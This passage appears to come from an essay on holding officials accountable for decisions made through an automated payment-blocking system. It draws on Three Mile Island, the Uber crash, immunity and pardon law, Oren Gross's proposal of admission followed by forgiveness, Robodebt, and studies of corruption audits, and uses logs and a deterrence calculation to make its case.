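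One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. Early accounts blamed them, although the panel was misleading.

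The operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, which was not Vasquez's decision.

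In the payment case, the obvious person to hold responsible is duty officer 31, who was on shift when the system blocked the tenant's rent. The log entry names officer 31 but not official B, who appears only in the record of the threshold change. The system blocks about 2,200 payments during an eight-hour shift, and the bank carries out each block before the officer sees it. A Treasury spokesman could still say truthfully that a trained officer was supervising the system.

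A few more log fields would make that defence difficult:

- what the officer's screen showed, including any warning
- how long the officer had to act, and how many other blocks arrived during that time
- whether the officer had authority to stop or reverse a block
- what managers did about the officer's earlier objections

These fields could also count against the officer. If the screen had shown "doubtful match" for ten minutes with nothing else in the queue, it would be fair to blame officer 31.

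### Immunity, pardons and secrecy

American law makes it very hard to hold a president personally liable for emergency action. Since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), nobody has been able to win damages from a president for official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court added absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. It also restricted prosecutors' use of official acts as evidence in cases about private conduct, so even a perfect record of a presidential order might never reach a jury.

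Other officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Courts often look for an earlier ruling on similar facts, and there may be none about an AI system's match threshold. IEEPA also protects people from liability for anything they do in good faith under it. This protection makes sense for a bank that obeys a Treasury order, but it would probably cover official B too.

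The tenant could try to sue the government for the $75 late fee. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence by federal employees, but excludes those based on an employee carrying out a statute with due care, even if the statute is invalid. It also excludes claims for damage caused by the "fiscal operations of the Treasury". Congress could avoid disputes over these exclusions by creating a small compensation fund in the law that authorises the system.

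A president can pardon federal crimes even before a trial. During the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Extensive handwritten notes by the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger allowed prosecutors to charge him with lying to investigators. President George H. W. Bush ended the case by pardoning him in December 1992, 12 days before his trial was due to start. A pardon does not end civil claims, though, or prevent Congress from investigating.

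Secrecy can stop a case before a court considers the facts. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, had a name similar to a terrorism suspect's. Macedonian officials detained him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it would have risked exposing state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000. The tenant might face the same obstacle in a dispute over intelligence report 212. Congress could reduce it by letting a judge review the full log in private and decide the claim, with a lawyer who has security clearance arguing for the tenant.

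### Open admission and later forgiveness

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues that an official may sometimes have to break the law to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks stretching the law to permit the act would leave a dangerous precedent for calmer times, so the official should instead break the law, admit it openly, and let the public decide what follows. Legislators might pass a law forgiving the official, prosecutors might decline to bring charges, or voters might re-elect the government. But prosecutors might also charge the official, or the government might pay damages to the victims.

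The proposal depends on this uncertainty, because an official who cannot count on forgiveness will break the law only when the danger seems worth the personal risk. The act also remains illegal, so the next official cannot cite it as authority. A log could show whether an admission was complete. If the Treasury secretary confessed to 50 unlawful blocks and the log contained 5,000, the public would know that the confession was false.

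The main difficulty is that forgiveness can become routine. South African police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville in March 1960, and the following year parliament passed a law protecting officials from liability, backdated to the day of the shootings. It passed another after police killed protesters in Soweto in 1976. Parliament represented the white minority, so the officials were judged mostly by people they had not harmed. In the payment case, suspected supporters of a foreign network would be similarly unpopular, and the public might readily forgive their mistreatment.

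Officials also have little reason to confess if they expect forgiveness after getting caught. President George W. Bush acknowledged a secret programme of wiretapping without warrants only after *The New York Times* reported it in 2005. Three years later Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. The companies received the benefit Gross describes without the open admission that was supposed to come first.

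Legislators can make immunity conditional on disclosure. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty for political crimes only to individuals who applied and disclosed all relevant facts. It refused most applicants, though prosecutors later charged few of them. Congress could set a similar condition in advance by excluding any unlogged action from later immunity. That would at least give officials a reason to keep the log complete.

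### A deterrence calculation

An official who is considering an unlawful order may care less about what the log contains than about the chance of punishment:

- Chance of punishment = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected

| Detection | Sanction once detected | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |

With sanctions at 2%, an excellent log raises detection from 10% to 90% but the chance of punishment only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Increasing sanctions to 50% without improving the log raises that chance to 5%. Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since sanctions can rise fiftyfold from 2% and detection only tenfold from 10%. Once sanctions are at 50%, the same improvement in detection adds 40 percentage points to the chance of punishment instead of 1.6.

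This calculation leaves out the harm that exposure does on its own. Suppose that punishment costs an official 100 units and exposure costs e units:

- Expected cost = chance of detection × (e + chance of a sanction × 100)

Better detection alone gives an expected harm to the official of 0.9 × (e + 2), and more frequent sanctions alone give 0.1 × (e + 50), where e is the harm from public exposure on a scale where punishment is 100. The two are equal when e is 4, so the better log deters more if exposure hurts an official more than 4% as much as punishment does. That seems quite likely for someone who cares about a professional reputation, but a log that never names anyone would have much less effect.

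Detection and sanctions also affect each other. Investigators who find a violation within weeks are more likely to find the official still in the job, and they depend less on a confession if they have a good record.

### Who paid for Robodebt

Robodebt shows that a thorough review can come too late to punish most of the people it finds at fault. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. They included Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, former heads of the department that ran the scheme, who had 25 breaches between them. Neither could be sanctioned because both had left the public service. Only four of the 12 still worked there, and one of those retired before the penalty took effect, so at most three faced a reprimand, fine or demotion.

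The commission named the two former department heads but kept the other ten anonymous, partly so that those who had left would not lose their current jobs. Anonymity may be fair to individuals, but it reduces the consequences of being found out.

The royal commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. An official inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, and the investigation began in April 2025. In findings published on 11 March 2026, the NACC (2026) concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

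Neither is likely to face trial. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and that the remaining evidence was too weak for a referral to prosecutors. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, anti-corruption bodies can compel people to answer questions, and in return the law prevents prosecutors from using those answers against them. An automatic log is not compelled testimony, so prosecutors could generally use it. It might prove that Withnell sent a misleading document, but probably not that he meant to mislead.

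The NACC cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal forward, because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. In February 2015 he had signed a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation, but by March a draft of the cabinet proposal stated the opposite. Monash Lens argues that ministers can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". A dated record of what a minister read and signed makes that claim harder to sustain, but in this case it was not enough for a finding of corruption.

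The victims secured more compensation after the royal commission published thousands of documents that their lawyers had not seen when they settled the class action in 2021. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court has ruled on that claim, but under the settlement that Beach approved in June 2026, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million of taxpayers' money on top of the original A$112 million. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of the new money, or roughly A$3,800 each before deductions. Some will wait until July 2028 to be paid.

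It is less clear whether the scandal changed how officials behave. The NACC reports that the government has carried out the royal commission's recommendations on cabinet proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. But The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026), a party statement, cites a later Ombudsman report finding that the welfare agencies had failed to comply with social security law for six years.

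### Does exposure change official conduct?

Experiments on corruption suggest that exposure works best when someone with power over the official acts on it. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Projects normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Telling villages that their project would certainly be audited reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

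Informing voters has also had disappointing results. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) combined coordinated trials of campaigns that told voters how their politicians had performed, and found no overall evidence that the campaigns changed how people voted. In Brazil, where the government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to politicians' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections.

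These studies concern local officials and missing money, and a president's staff in an emergency may respond differently. For the Treasury, the studies suggest that posting the log online would deter official B less than knowing that an auditor would read the threshold decision and could refer it to a prosecutor.
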